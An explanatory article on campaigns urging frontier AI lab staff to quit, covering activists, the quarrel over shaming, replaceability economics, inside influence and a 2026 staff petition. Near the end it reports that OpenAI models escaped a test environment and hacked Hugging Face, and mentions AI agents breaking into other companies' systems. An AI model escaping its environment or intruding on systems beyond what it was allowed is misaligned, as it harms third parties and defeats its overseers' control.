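# Calls for frontier AI researchers to quit capabilities work

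## Who asks researchers to leave, and what they ask

Since about 2023, a small number of critics have asked researchers and engineers at frontier labs to quit their jobs. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The critics fear that these companies will build superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. Most campaigners who share that fear instead ask governments for a pause, an agreed or enforced halt to the training of more powerful models. The call to quit reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, as Fortune (2026) reported, called on other employees to follow.

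Capabilities work is the research and engineering that makes AI models more powerful. Much of it goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Safety work is research meant to make models behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. The two are hard to separate in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, came partly out of safety research, but it also turned text predictors into chatbots that companies could sell. Anyone who wants capabilities staff to leave and safety staff to stay therefore has to say how to tell the two kinds of work apart, and some of those calling on researchers to quit think the distinction is not worth making.

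### The premise

The call combines a claim about danger with a claim about responsibility. The starkest account of the danger is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, they concluded that nobody knows how to align an advanced AI's actions with human interests. If so, they argue, a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, whichever company or country made it. The call to quit requires much less certainty. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and is the most persistent of the callers, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) that she put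 the chance of disaster at perhaps 50 to 60 per cent. She said humanity might get lucky, but still called the risk intolerable. The claim about responsibility is that if a project has a fair chance of killing everyone, it is wrong to help with it, however good one's reasons for taking the job.

### Four requests that sound alike

People who make or repeat the call often run together four requests, which ask different people to do different things.

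The mildest request is not to join a lab in the first place. A candidate who agrees gives up a job offer, but not shares, colleagues or a half-finished project. Those who give this advice usually mean it to cover safety jobs too. They argue that most safety research at the labs either helps the company build its next model or gives it an excuse to continue, and that anyone who can pass a frontier lab's interviews can already do good work at an independent research group or in policy. The main example is Joe Carlsmith, who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In a long explanation of his decision, he said that the technology such companies build has a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout", and later drew attention to the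 episode again in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, a post linking to a magazine interview about it.

Asking researchers to leave capabilities work is different from asking them to leave the lab, because they can move to its safety team. This request appeals to people who want a pause but also value the safety research that labs produce. Some of them would accept a lab job that is almost entirely safety work, or one whose holder has publicly committed to specific ways of using their leverage. But the line between safety and capabilities work is blurred, so a transfer that changes a researcher's job title may not change what the company gets from their work.

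Elmore goes further and asks everyone to leave, including safety staff. She put this most plainly in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), posted that April on the effective altruism forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many lab safety staff come from it. "Wake up and quit," she told them. She granted that joining made some sense when the labs were small, because a few safety-minded recruits might have shaped their culture. In 2016 she herself thought it was worth trying to get such people into OpenAI. She said ChatGPT ended that chance, because the companies now had a valuable product, a method that worked and rivals to beat.

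One reader asked Elmore what would happen if effective altruists left the labs all at once. She answered that almost nothing would change at the labs, but the movement outside would become clearer and less impotent. Her case for quitting barely depends on slowing the companies; she wants the people who leave to speak freely again. She argued that a lab job keeps people quiet through confidentiality agreements, the wish to stay employable and loyalty to friends who work there.

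*Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*, a 2023 post, makes the same request with fewer distinctions. It names Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Meta, and promises readers at all of them that the catastrophe will not happen if they quit. It offers a template for a resignation email, an assurance that no contract can force anyone to stay, and help finding other work. In the comments, a reader objected that someone less worried would fill the vacancy. Within a few exchanges, the discussion turned to a strike demanding that labs drop capabilities research in favour of safety, and then to a union.

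The remaining request is to stay but speak out, which can include going on strike. It has by far the most visible support inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a petition asking the US government to back a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, suggests that these highly prized employees could organise, as workers at Amazon and Google have at times, to demand a say in how their companies evaluate models and which research gets resources.

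The petition seems to conflict with Elmore's claim that lab jobs silence people, since 1,100 lab employees signed it. Her defenders could fairly answer that asking Washington for a way to control the pace is much milder than saying one's employer should stop. The requests also compete, because an employee who resigns cannot sign the next staff petition or join the strike, and one who stays to petition continues the work that the other callers want stopped. Coxon asked colleagues whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which could be read as advice to leave or to bargain.

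### Campaigners who ask for something else

Yudkowsky supplied the premise, but his principal demand is for governments to agree to an international treaty, not for lab staff to resign. Elmore described the treaty as the highest goal that MIRI shares with PauseAI US. Before the book was published, Yudkowsky presented his own role as giving a warning. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody eventually had to tell people plainly what was going on and wait for their reaction.

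PauseAI, the international group that Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, also wants governments to sign a treaty pausing the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published by the group, describes its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers as engineers who spent years in the industry and left over the danger. Coxon's resignation gave PauseAI its best opportunity so far, and the chief executive, Maxime Fournes, responded in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*. He asked people who work in AI safety to drop what they were doing and brief journalists and legislators, and everyone else to join protests and speak up. He also proposed that Donald Trump negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, but he did not ask for more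 resignations.

PauseAI US has separate leadership but formally seeks the same treaty. Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026 to be closer to elected officials, and told Shapira that the group had come to focus less on protests outside company offices. The call to quit is therefore more her own campaign than the group's.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI because they wanted to break the law in protest and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other StopAI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A blockade stops employees from working for an afternoon, but it is aimed at the company and doesn't appeal to employees' consciences. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Kirchner had disappeared after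 an alleged assault on another StopAI leader, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. StopAI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always kept to nonviolence.

Reichstadter came closer to addressing employees when he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025. He demanded that the company stop its "reckless actions" and called on its managers and staff to do "everything in their power" to stop companies from racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Taken literally, that could include resigning, but an employee could also respond by organising colleagues or refusing a task. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began a separate strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet flew from Amsterdam to join him. They too demanded an end to the race.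 PauseAI said it respected all three men and that they were acting on their own behalf.

### The quarrel over shaming

Unlike the other campaigners, Elmore names people. On social media and in interviews, she has attacked individual employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and sympathetic commentators too. She comments freely on their motives as well as their jobs.

She defended this to Shapira in some detail. If she humbly asks lab employees whether they have considered the danger, she said, they will answer that they have, for ten years, and recite the company's reasons why it must build the technology. She argued that the polite question lets them feel thoughtful, and that her best chance of getting past that is to touch a sore spot and make them examine themselves. A good person, she said, will eventually care more about what happens to the world than about the insult. She also refuses to give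 the benefit of the doubt, which she thinks the industry depends on. She calls that benefit of the doubt "toxic charity", a rule of debate under which nobody may mention a motive that the person who has it would deny.

Shapira supports PauseAI US and agrees with much of this. He thinks it is useful, and too rare, to tell someone that taking a certain job is wrong, as Elmore does. He objects to her also declaring what is going on in that person's head. Some of those guesses will be wrong, and someone who knows that a guess is false has a good excuse to ignore the moral argument that came with it. When he pressed her on a claim about one new OpenAI employee's private hopes, she readily agreed that she was speculating. A reader of the 2023 post had made a similar complaint, writing that appeals of the form "you already know I am right and are lying to yourself" tend to irritate people. The reader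 compared them to a Christian telling an atheist that he secretly believes, or the reverse.

The evidence that shaming works is only anecdotal. Elmore describes targets who were stung, but that is some way short of resigning. There is slightly better evidence that shaming affects bystanders. The journalist Mordechai Rorvig, in a passage Elmore reproduces, wrote that he had felt some understanding for Carlsmith until Elmore's one-word verdict made him ask whether he had been too forgiving. Rorvig is only one bystander, but bystanders also include the people deciding whether to apply for these jobs.

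Yudkowsky objected strongly, according to Elmore, whose account of their long private conversation is the only one on record. She told Shapira that he had repeatedly compared her treatment of AI company employees to executing prisoners of war. She said he disliked what he called a "woke" dynamic of punishing people who fail to go along, and feared what she would do with power in his movement. She replied that the employees were not prisoners, that they really were building AI, and that she had only made them feel shame, with words, from a distance.

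The dispute divided the two groups that share the movement's best-known name, PauseAI and PauseAI US. After violent attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his home, PauseAI had already explained that it avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, whether or not they work. Matilda da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, warned readers that PauseAI US was a separate body with a different approach. Then in 2026 PauseAI emailed its supporters to say that it disendorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. On principle, the email argued that the problem is what people do, not who they are, and that attacks on character conflict with a commitment to nonviolence. On tactics, it argued that a movement cannot vilify people and then expect them to negotiate.

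Many people who welcomed the separation disliked PauseAI's reasons for it. They said it was absurd to class criticism of character as violence, since people judge character to decide whom to trust, and someone's actions are among the best evidence of it. If Elmore had been unfair to particular people, they argued, her fault was being wrong about them, and she should judge them more accurately. Others questioned why lab employees should have more say than the one vote every citizen has. Yudkowsky publicly backed the decision to cut ties, without endorsing each of PauseAI's reasons. Perhaps the most workable suggestion was that organisations should stick to facts they can check, such as a company's broken promise, and leave verdicts on character to individuals, because a group's verdict becomes a party line that thousands repeat about someone they have never met.

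Elmore intensified the dispute further by writing that AI developers might one day face something like the Nuremberg trials, the prosecutions of Nazi leaders after the Second World War. Opponents took this as a threat to punish people under laws that did not exist when they acted. They also argued that adversaries fight harder when they cannot retreat. Defenders answered that civilised societies hold trials instead of resorting to violence, and that anyone who believes a company is endangering all of humanity would naturally want a court to investigate. For a campaign that wants resignations, the argument about retreat seems stronger. The prospect of prosecution can push people to quit only if they expect to fare better by leaving early than by staying, and a threat against every employee, past and present, gives them no reason to expect that.

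### Those who reject the premise

None of this matters to people who think the danger is overstated. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, begin their reply by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They complain that the other side has no standard argument to answer, so they treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one and criticize its lack of evidence. Jakub Kraus (2025), a more neutral reader, treats the book's case as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare. That is a weaker objection than it may look, because someone who agrees with Elmore that a coin-flip's chance of catastrophe is intolerable doesn't need the questions to be settled if they leave a high enough risk.

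Other critics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but reject the rest of the argument for leaving. In a comment on Elmore's 2025 post, one argued that today's systems and their near successors look pretty safe, and that a pause would be harder to achieve than any past arms treaty because AI has enormous commercial value as well as military uses. The main disagreement may be over whether coordination is more tractable than alignment. Elmore replied that it is, because countries have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, whereas nobody has a workable way to align a superintelligence. Many lab employees believe the reverse, and if they are right, researchers who leave are abandoning the problem that can be solved. Some of them call the advice to stay away from labs selective fatalism. They argue that if the labs have even a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence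 safely, a researcher who raises that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point has done more good than most people could hope to do.

Some capabilities researchers share much of the critics' worry but keep working. One at Anthropic has written in favour of slowing AI progress five- to tenfold, and considers the acceleration from capabilities work a downside. The researcher stays because it seems valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way.

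## How much one departure slows the work

The most common objection to calls to quit is that quitting would change almost nothing. Suppose an engineer on a pretraining team resigns. The lab hires the next best applicant, who soon does nearly the same work nearly as well. The next model comes out at about the same time, and the engineer has given up a salary for nothing. On this view, a worker's effect on a project is the difference between what they do and what their successor would have done, which may be tiny. The reader who raised this objection to *Do you work at an AI lab?* added that the successor would probably care less about the danger.

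The careers charity 80,000 Hours did much to spread the replaceability argument among effective altruists, but later withdrew the simple version of it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). In it, Benjamin Todd describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's true effect is smaller than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job. Todd still thought that was right, but it doesn't show how much smaller the effect is. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the first choice may be much better than the second. Even if replaceability halves the effect of taking a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large. Todd apologised for the charity's earlier claims, which it had sometimes used as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

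He also noted that many moral theories reject the excuse. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Elmore expects little slowdown anyway, so her request can rest on this moral argument alone. Anyone who hopes that departures will delay superintelligence has to estimate how long the delay would be.

Todd also notes that the successor has to come from somewhere. If a lab poaches a researcher from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy to fill. The chain of hires ends either with someone who would otherwise have worked outside frontier AI, in which case the industry has as many people as before, or with a job that stays empty.

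### A supply-and-demand estimate

Economists have a standard way of estimating how often each outcome happens. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the formula, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains the reasoning for people choosing a career. Both discuss someone joining an industry, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to someone leaving.

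When a researcher leaves the industry, the labs are one person short at the going rate, so they bid pay up very slightly. The higher pay attracts some people from other work, and labs decide that some posts are no longer worth filling. The new recruits and the unfilled posts together account for the one missing person, but only the unfilled posts are a loss of labour.

The size of each response depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when pay rises by 1 per cent. Call the elasticity of supply e_s: it measures how many more people offer to do the work. Call the elasticity of demand e_d: it measures how many fewer people the labs want, taken as a positive number. A small pay rise then brings in people in proportion to e_s and removes posts in proportion to e_d, so the share of the departure that is a real loss is

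e_d / (e_d + e_s).

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The inputs below are assumed, because nobody has measured them for AI researchers.

| Case | e_d | e_s | Jobs lost per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful engineers | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Scarce specialists | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Scarce specialists whom labs want at almost any price | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

In the first case, the industry loses one engineer for every four who leave, and in the second, it loses two specialists for every three. Even in trades that economists have studied, the elasticities are very uncertain. 80,000 Hours mentions one study that estimated the elasticity of the supply of nurses to an individual hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that revised it to 0.1. With e_d at 1, these estimates would put the loss from one departure between 0.21 and 0.91 of a job.

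The third case is easy to overlook because people who call top researchers irreplaceable usually mean that there are few of them, which makes e_s small. But if labs will pay almost anything to fill a post, e_d is small too, and they will outbid universities and other companies until they have someone. That seems plausible. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025. A company spending that much has little reason to leave a post empty over a somewhat higher salary.

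Kuhn thinks the truth is often nearer the other extreme. He argues that some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire everyone who is good enough rather than filling a set number of posts. If a frontier lab hires that way, a person who leaves doesn't open a place for anyone else, and the loss is close to a whole job. A commenter replied that firms set their standard according to how crowded the field is, so if enough people leave, the standard falls and others get in. Todd, commenting on the same post, guessed that one more worker typically adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

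The formula also describes only small changes, so it doesn't fit a mass resignation. Labs can replace the first few people who leave with their best applicants, but later replacements will be weaker, and eventually the labs will run out of people who can do the work. Each departure therefore slows the work more if many others leave too. This is perhaps the best practical argument for calling on everyone at once, as Elmore does, instead of persuading people one by one.

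### Hiring, pay and retention

There are good figures on how people move between labs, but they don't settle which case is closest to the truth. The largest count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's figure fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

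Suppose 1,000 of those 20,900 people, nearly 5 per cent, gave up frontier work. The lasting loss would be about 1.2 per cent of the workforce in one of the table's two main cases and 3.2 per cent in the other, or somewhat more once the better replacements were used up.

Most of Anthropic's 22 hires per departure would have joined anyway, so the ratio doesn't prove that its staff are easy to replace. A resignation is offset only if it causes the company to make an additional hire, and a company that already takes everyone it considers good enough can't easily do that. Departure figures also include people who merely changed employer. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous year, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so their departures took little or no labour away from the race.

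Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent. All four therefore replace people routinely, which suggests that they can absorb a few more departures.

The market for ordinary engineers looks much like the first case in the table. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found more experienced candidates per opening across the technology industry than at any time in the past decade. Large technology companies had cut their hiring of new graduates by about 65 per cent since 2019. A lab that loses a competent programmer therefore has many possible replacements.

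Pay at the labs suggests that other skills are much scarcer. Fortune (2026) put some base salaries at Anthropic above $400,000, and Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that by November the company's wage bill had passed $100,000 per employee per month. We would expect high pay if few people could do the work and labs badly wanted them, that is, if e_s and e_d were both low. But the formula depends on the ratio of e_s to e_d, which can't be worked out from pay alone.

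### What the model leaves out

The model compares the industry before a departure with the industry after it has fully adjusted, and leaves out the time in between. If a lab takes three months to find a successor, who then works at half speed for another three, it loses four and a half months of work even if the successor is eventually just as good. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research teams depend on trust and on knowledge built up over long periods, so a departure can also interrupt colleagues' projects. This slowdown is real but temporary, and a rival lab may reach the same result in the meantime.

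A shortage of computing power reduces the effect of a departure. Labs test ideas by training models, and they don't have enough chips to test every idea. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought asked AI researchers what would hold back progress if labs had abundant intellectual labour. Most named the time it takes to run experiments, and one said there was already a backlog. If more researchers would add little, losing a few shouldn't slow progress much. That can't hold for large losses, though. A lab with all of OpenAI's chips and a staff who thought ten times more slowly would surely fall behind, because they couldn't design experiments fast enough to keep the chips busy.

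The model also treats everyone in a job as equally skilled, which may be its worst simplification. In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments, Coelho asked how many of the very best researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of progress for a year, if labs could replace them at once. One reader, who said they had no special knowledge of the field, guessed between 25 and 1,000, and most likely no more than 250. The reader assumed that the three biggest American labs had 25,000 staff and that a small elite did far more than the rest. If the right 100 people could halve the pace by quitting, each would account for about half a per cent of it, 125 times the average employee's share. These numbers are guesswork, but they show that an average is a poor guide to how much a particular researcher's departure would slow the work.

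More rarely, a person is hard to replace because they champion an unfashionable approach. When researchers first proposed that language models would keep improving predictably with size, many academics doubted it. If OpenAI had not invested heavily in the idea, another lab might have taken years to try it. Now that every frontier lab trains large language models, few of their employees are hard to replace in this way.

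### "Better me than the alternative"

Some people see replaceability as a reason to take a lab job, because if someone will do the work anyway, it should be someone who worries about the risks. One critic, who always says no when software engineers ask whether to join a frontier lab, says this argument makes three assumptions.

The case for a worried engineer working at a frontier lab assumes first that the engineer will be no better at the job than whoever else would get it, and so won't speed up capabilities. The critic grants that this may be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on an engineer not being too good at the job. The case also assumes that the engineer will noticeably improve safety. The critic doubts this because commercial pressure steers the labs' safety research towards the next product, and chances to blow the whistle are rare. Finally, it assumes that there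 is nothing better to do elsewhere because policy is hopeless. The critic considers this an avoidable mistake, since many policymakers privately admit to being worried, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis could quickly change what is possible.

The first two assumptions are in tension, because they require the engineer to be easy to replace in the part of the job that does harm and hard to replace in the part that does good. Both could be true, since people who can program well are more common than people who can program well and worry about extinction. But showing this takes more than the observation that someone else would take the job.

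The third assumption concerns the leaver's next job, which also counts towards the effect of resigning. The critic suggests policy work at organisations such as MIRI, the research institute RAND or a government AI security institute, and technical work at independent safety groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Replaceability applies there too, because a leaver who beats another applicant to a policy job adds only the difference between their work and what the other applicant would have done. However, 80,000 Hours expects newcomers to add more than half a job in the charity sector, where people want the work for its own sake and don't leave when pay falls, and close to a whole job at organisations that struggle to find anyone suitable. On these estimates, an engineer who left a lab for a safety charity might take a quarter of a job away from capabilities work and add more than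 half of one to safety work, so most of the benefit would come from the new job.

Someone who quits and then does nothing useful forgoes that benefit. Quitting can also reduce donations. An employee who donates 30 per cent of a $400,000 salary gives $120,000 a year, which might pay for another person at a small nonprofit, and hardly any successor would give as much. This is a reason to stay only for employees who donate.

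### When AI does more of the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI.

This could make each remaining person matter more. SignalFire describes engineers who now do alone what used to take five or six specialists. If one of them leaves, all of that work stops at once. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a way to quantify this. Its model counts L researchers who have automated a fraction f of their work as L / (1 − f) researchers, so with 90 per cent automated, each person does the work of ten.

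But the lab's total output has grown tenfold as well. If it has 1,000 researchers and one leaves, it loses a thousandth of its labour, whether AI does none of the work or 90 per cent of it. Automation raises a leaver's share only if the lab cuts its staff, and so far the labs have added staff. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce had grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 researchers today would have about 2,500 in a year, and each leaver's share would shrink accordingly.

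How much one departure slows the work depends as much on which tasks AI leaves to people as on how many researchers there are. As long as AI mostly writes code, it replaces the skill that is easiest to hire. Deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power is probably much harder to automate, and skill at it is a large part of what makes a few researchers so valuable.

Someone has to choose the goals and notice when the AI has gone wrong, which may give a few people a lot of power for a while. But if AI learns to choose experiments well, even the scarcest specialists may become easier to replace with software the lab already owns. Axios reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work. If they are right, an employee who waits until the danger is obvious to resign or strike may find that the lab no longer needs them.

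## Whether staying gives influence over the lab

An employee who quits a lab gives up inside influence, meaning whatever effect they could have had on its decisions, research or culture by staying. If a typical resignation removes only a fraction of one job from capabilities work, even modest inside influence could be worth more than the effect of resigning.

### The case for staying

80,000 Hours no longer excuses harmful jobs on the grounds that someone else would do them anyway, but it still thinks some people should work at frontier labs. Its advice, revised in 2024, is that "it's complicated". It expects the great majority of lab jobs to speed up dangerous AI, and tells readers to avoid work whose main effect is to do so. It favours jobs in safety research, security (such as preventing theft of trained models) and writing the company's safety policies. People in those jobs can study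 the strongest models, often before anyone outside can, and with more computing power than a university or nonprofit could afford. 80,000 Hours thinks such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

Carlsmith, for example, moved to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the written constitution that describes how Claude should behave. He did not think Anthropic was immune to the pressures of the AI race. But drafting the constitution gives a person more influence than commenting on it from outside, because the draft affects how the company trains a model that millions of people use.

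Employees can also influence a lab's decisions. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has described large companies as bureaucracies whose parts behave quite differently. An insider learns who will listen, perhaps the engineers who could adopt a safer training method, the team that decides what to lobby for, or a senior manager facing a high-stakes choice. Good practice can then spread to other companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to a model's capabilities prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Even so, it says the hope of changing a lab's culture or decisions should be a bonus, and probably not a big reason to take the job.

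The most direct argument against quitting is that people who stay can influence their colleagues. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that lab safety jobs do more harm than good. One reader replied that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a lab where some people keep saying "this could kill us all" will end up more careful than one where nobody does. The reader thought this probably justified even capabilities jobs. Managers can dismiss a safety researcher's worries as part of the job more easily than they can dismiss the worries of an engineer who builds the models. Capabilities staff may also see dangerous work that the company doesn't show its safety team, and so be better placed to warn a government.

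### If only the worried leave

Calls to quit mostly persuade people who already fear the technology. If they leave and less worried people replace them, the lab will care less about the risk.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 are seriously worried about catastrophe. Fifty of the worried staff resign, and the lab replaces them from a pool in which 5 per cent of applicants are worried. On average, 2.5 of the 50 recruits will be worried, so the lab will have 52.5 worried staff, and their share will have fallen from 10 per cent to 5.25 per cent.

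The result hardly changes if the lab can't fill every post. If a quarter of the 50 posts stay empty, as in the earlier case of plentiful engineers, the lab loses 1.25 per cent of its labour and almost half of its worried employees. The numbers are invented, but whenever worried employees are a small minority, those who leave make up a much larger share of that minority than of the workforce. One critic of quitting guessed on a forum, without giving a calculation, that shaming researchers into leaving would slow progress by 1 per cent and reduce the field's awareness of the risk by 10 per cent.

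Growth can dilute the minority even if nobody resigns. If the same lab grew by 152 per cent in a year, roughly as fast as Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown, and hired from the same pool, the worried share of its staff would fall from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. The worried staff would have to win over 76 colleagues to get back to 10 per cent.

None of this matters if worried employees don't change what the lab does, and Elmore thinks they don't. The forum critic disagreed, arguing that if these employees had quit years ago, AI agents would have started breaking into other companies' systems only about a year later than they did, and the labs would have disclosed less and covered up more.

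The best-known break-in is weak evidence that employing worried people makes a lab disclose incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet even if it had employed few worried people.

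### How influence fails

Elmore's main objection is capture, the gradual shift of an employee's judgement towards the employer's interests. She thinks it is absurd to expect one new employee to redirect a company of 1,000 that has investors to satisfy and a race to win. One of her readers added that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

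Lab employees usually receive part of their pay as unvested equity, company shares that they lose if they leave before a set date, so they always have a financial reason to stay a little longer. 80,000 Hours warns that some people stay longer than they think they should for this reason, and that colleagues can weaken a newcomer's concern about the risks. It doubts that many will reverse their views completely, because the leading labs take the risks at least somewhat seriously. As precautions, Elmore's reader suggested living on much less than the salary, keeping friends outside the company, and announcing in advance what would make you resign.

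There is little evidence on how common capture is. Employees' claims that they have kept their judgement are weak evidence, since captured employees would say the same. But critics can also use the accusation of capture to dismiss anyone at a lab who disagrees with them, including those with good reasons.

Restrictions on speech are easier to observe. The DeepMind researcher said that companies often require the right to edit podcast interviews, and that staff who cause trouble in the media soon lose permission to appear. The researcher therefore avoids some subjects in public, and considers this a reasonable trade for influence elsewhere in the company. A critic replied that if researchers can't casually mention that they wish the whole race would stop, their cheerful technical interviews mislead the public about how safe the situation is.

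Safety work can also help the company build better products, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Ellen argues that this is normal for safety research at labs. Techniques for inspecting a model can help engineers improve it, and a visible safety team helps the company recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

Some defenders of lab work accept that alignment and capabilities research overlap but say that nobody can avoid it. They argue that researchers can only learn to align advanced AI by working on real systems and the ways companies actually train them, so anyone who refuses to contribute to capabilities will contribute little to alignment either. One critic of the labs agreed that the two can't be separated, but argued that society should therefore slow both and use the time to strengthen its laws and other defences. The disagreement is mostly about whether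 there is time to wait. If superintelligence is coming soon regardless, alignment research that speeds it up a little is better than none, but that reasoning fails if a general slowdown is achievable.

The plan to stay and raise the alarm has problems of its own. The critic who always advises engineers against joining labs has three doubts about it:

- Labs will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff. A new recruit is unlikely to see more than the worried people already there, some of whom say privately that they would speak up.
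- A whistleblower usually gets one chance. Even if the law prevents the company from firing them, it can move them away from sensitive work, so they have a reason to keep waiting for better evidence.
- There may never be an obvious moment to act. Evidence that terrifies an engineer may not persuade a legislator.

The first doubt is a better argument against joining than against staying, because a senior researcher on a pretraining team already has the access that a recruit would lack. The other two apply to everyone. Ellen thinks insiders should stop waiting for a final emergency and reveal harms that courts can already deal with, such as illegal copying of training data.

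### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that lab employees signed in July 2026, is probably the largest attempt so far to use inside influence. The signers warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted an international effort, supported by the US, to develop the tools for pacing it. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them did not want a pause.

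The number of signers eventually reached 1,386. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count by company, which Andrew Trask made on 28 July using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
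| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The staff numbers include people who do no research, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved the same day shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though their own bosses supported the statement.

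OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition almost immediately. Their staff could have a lot of influence, but the timing better fits the explanation that staff asked for something their managers already wanted. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two weeks before the petition, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted prompt regulation of frontier AI.

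Soares, the MIRI author, called the petition progress but said it was still "softpedaling". He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost the petition many signatures.

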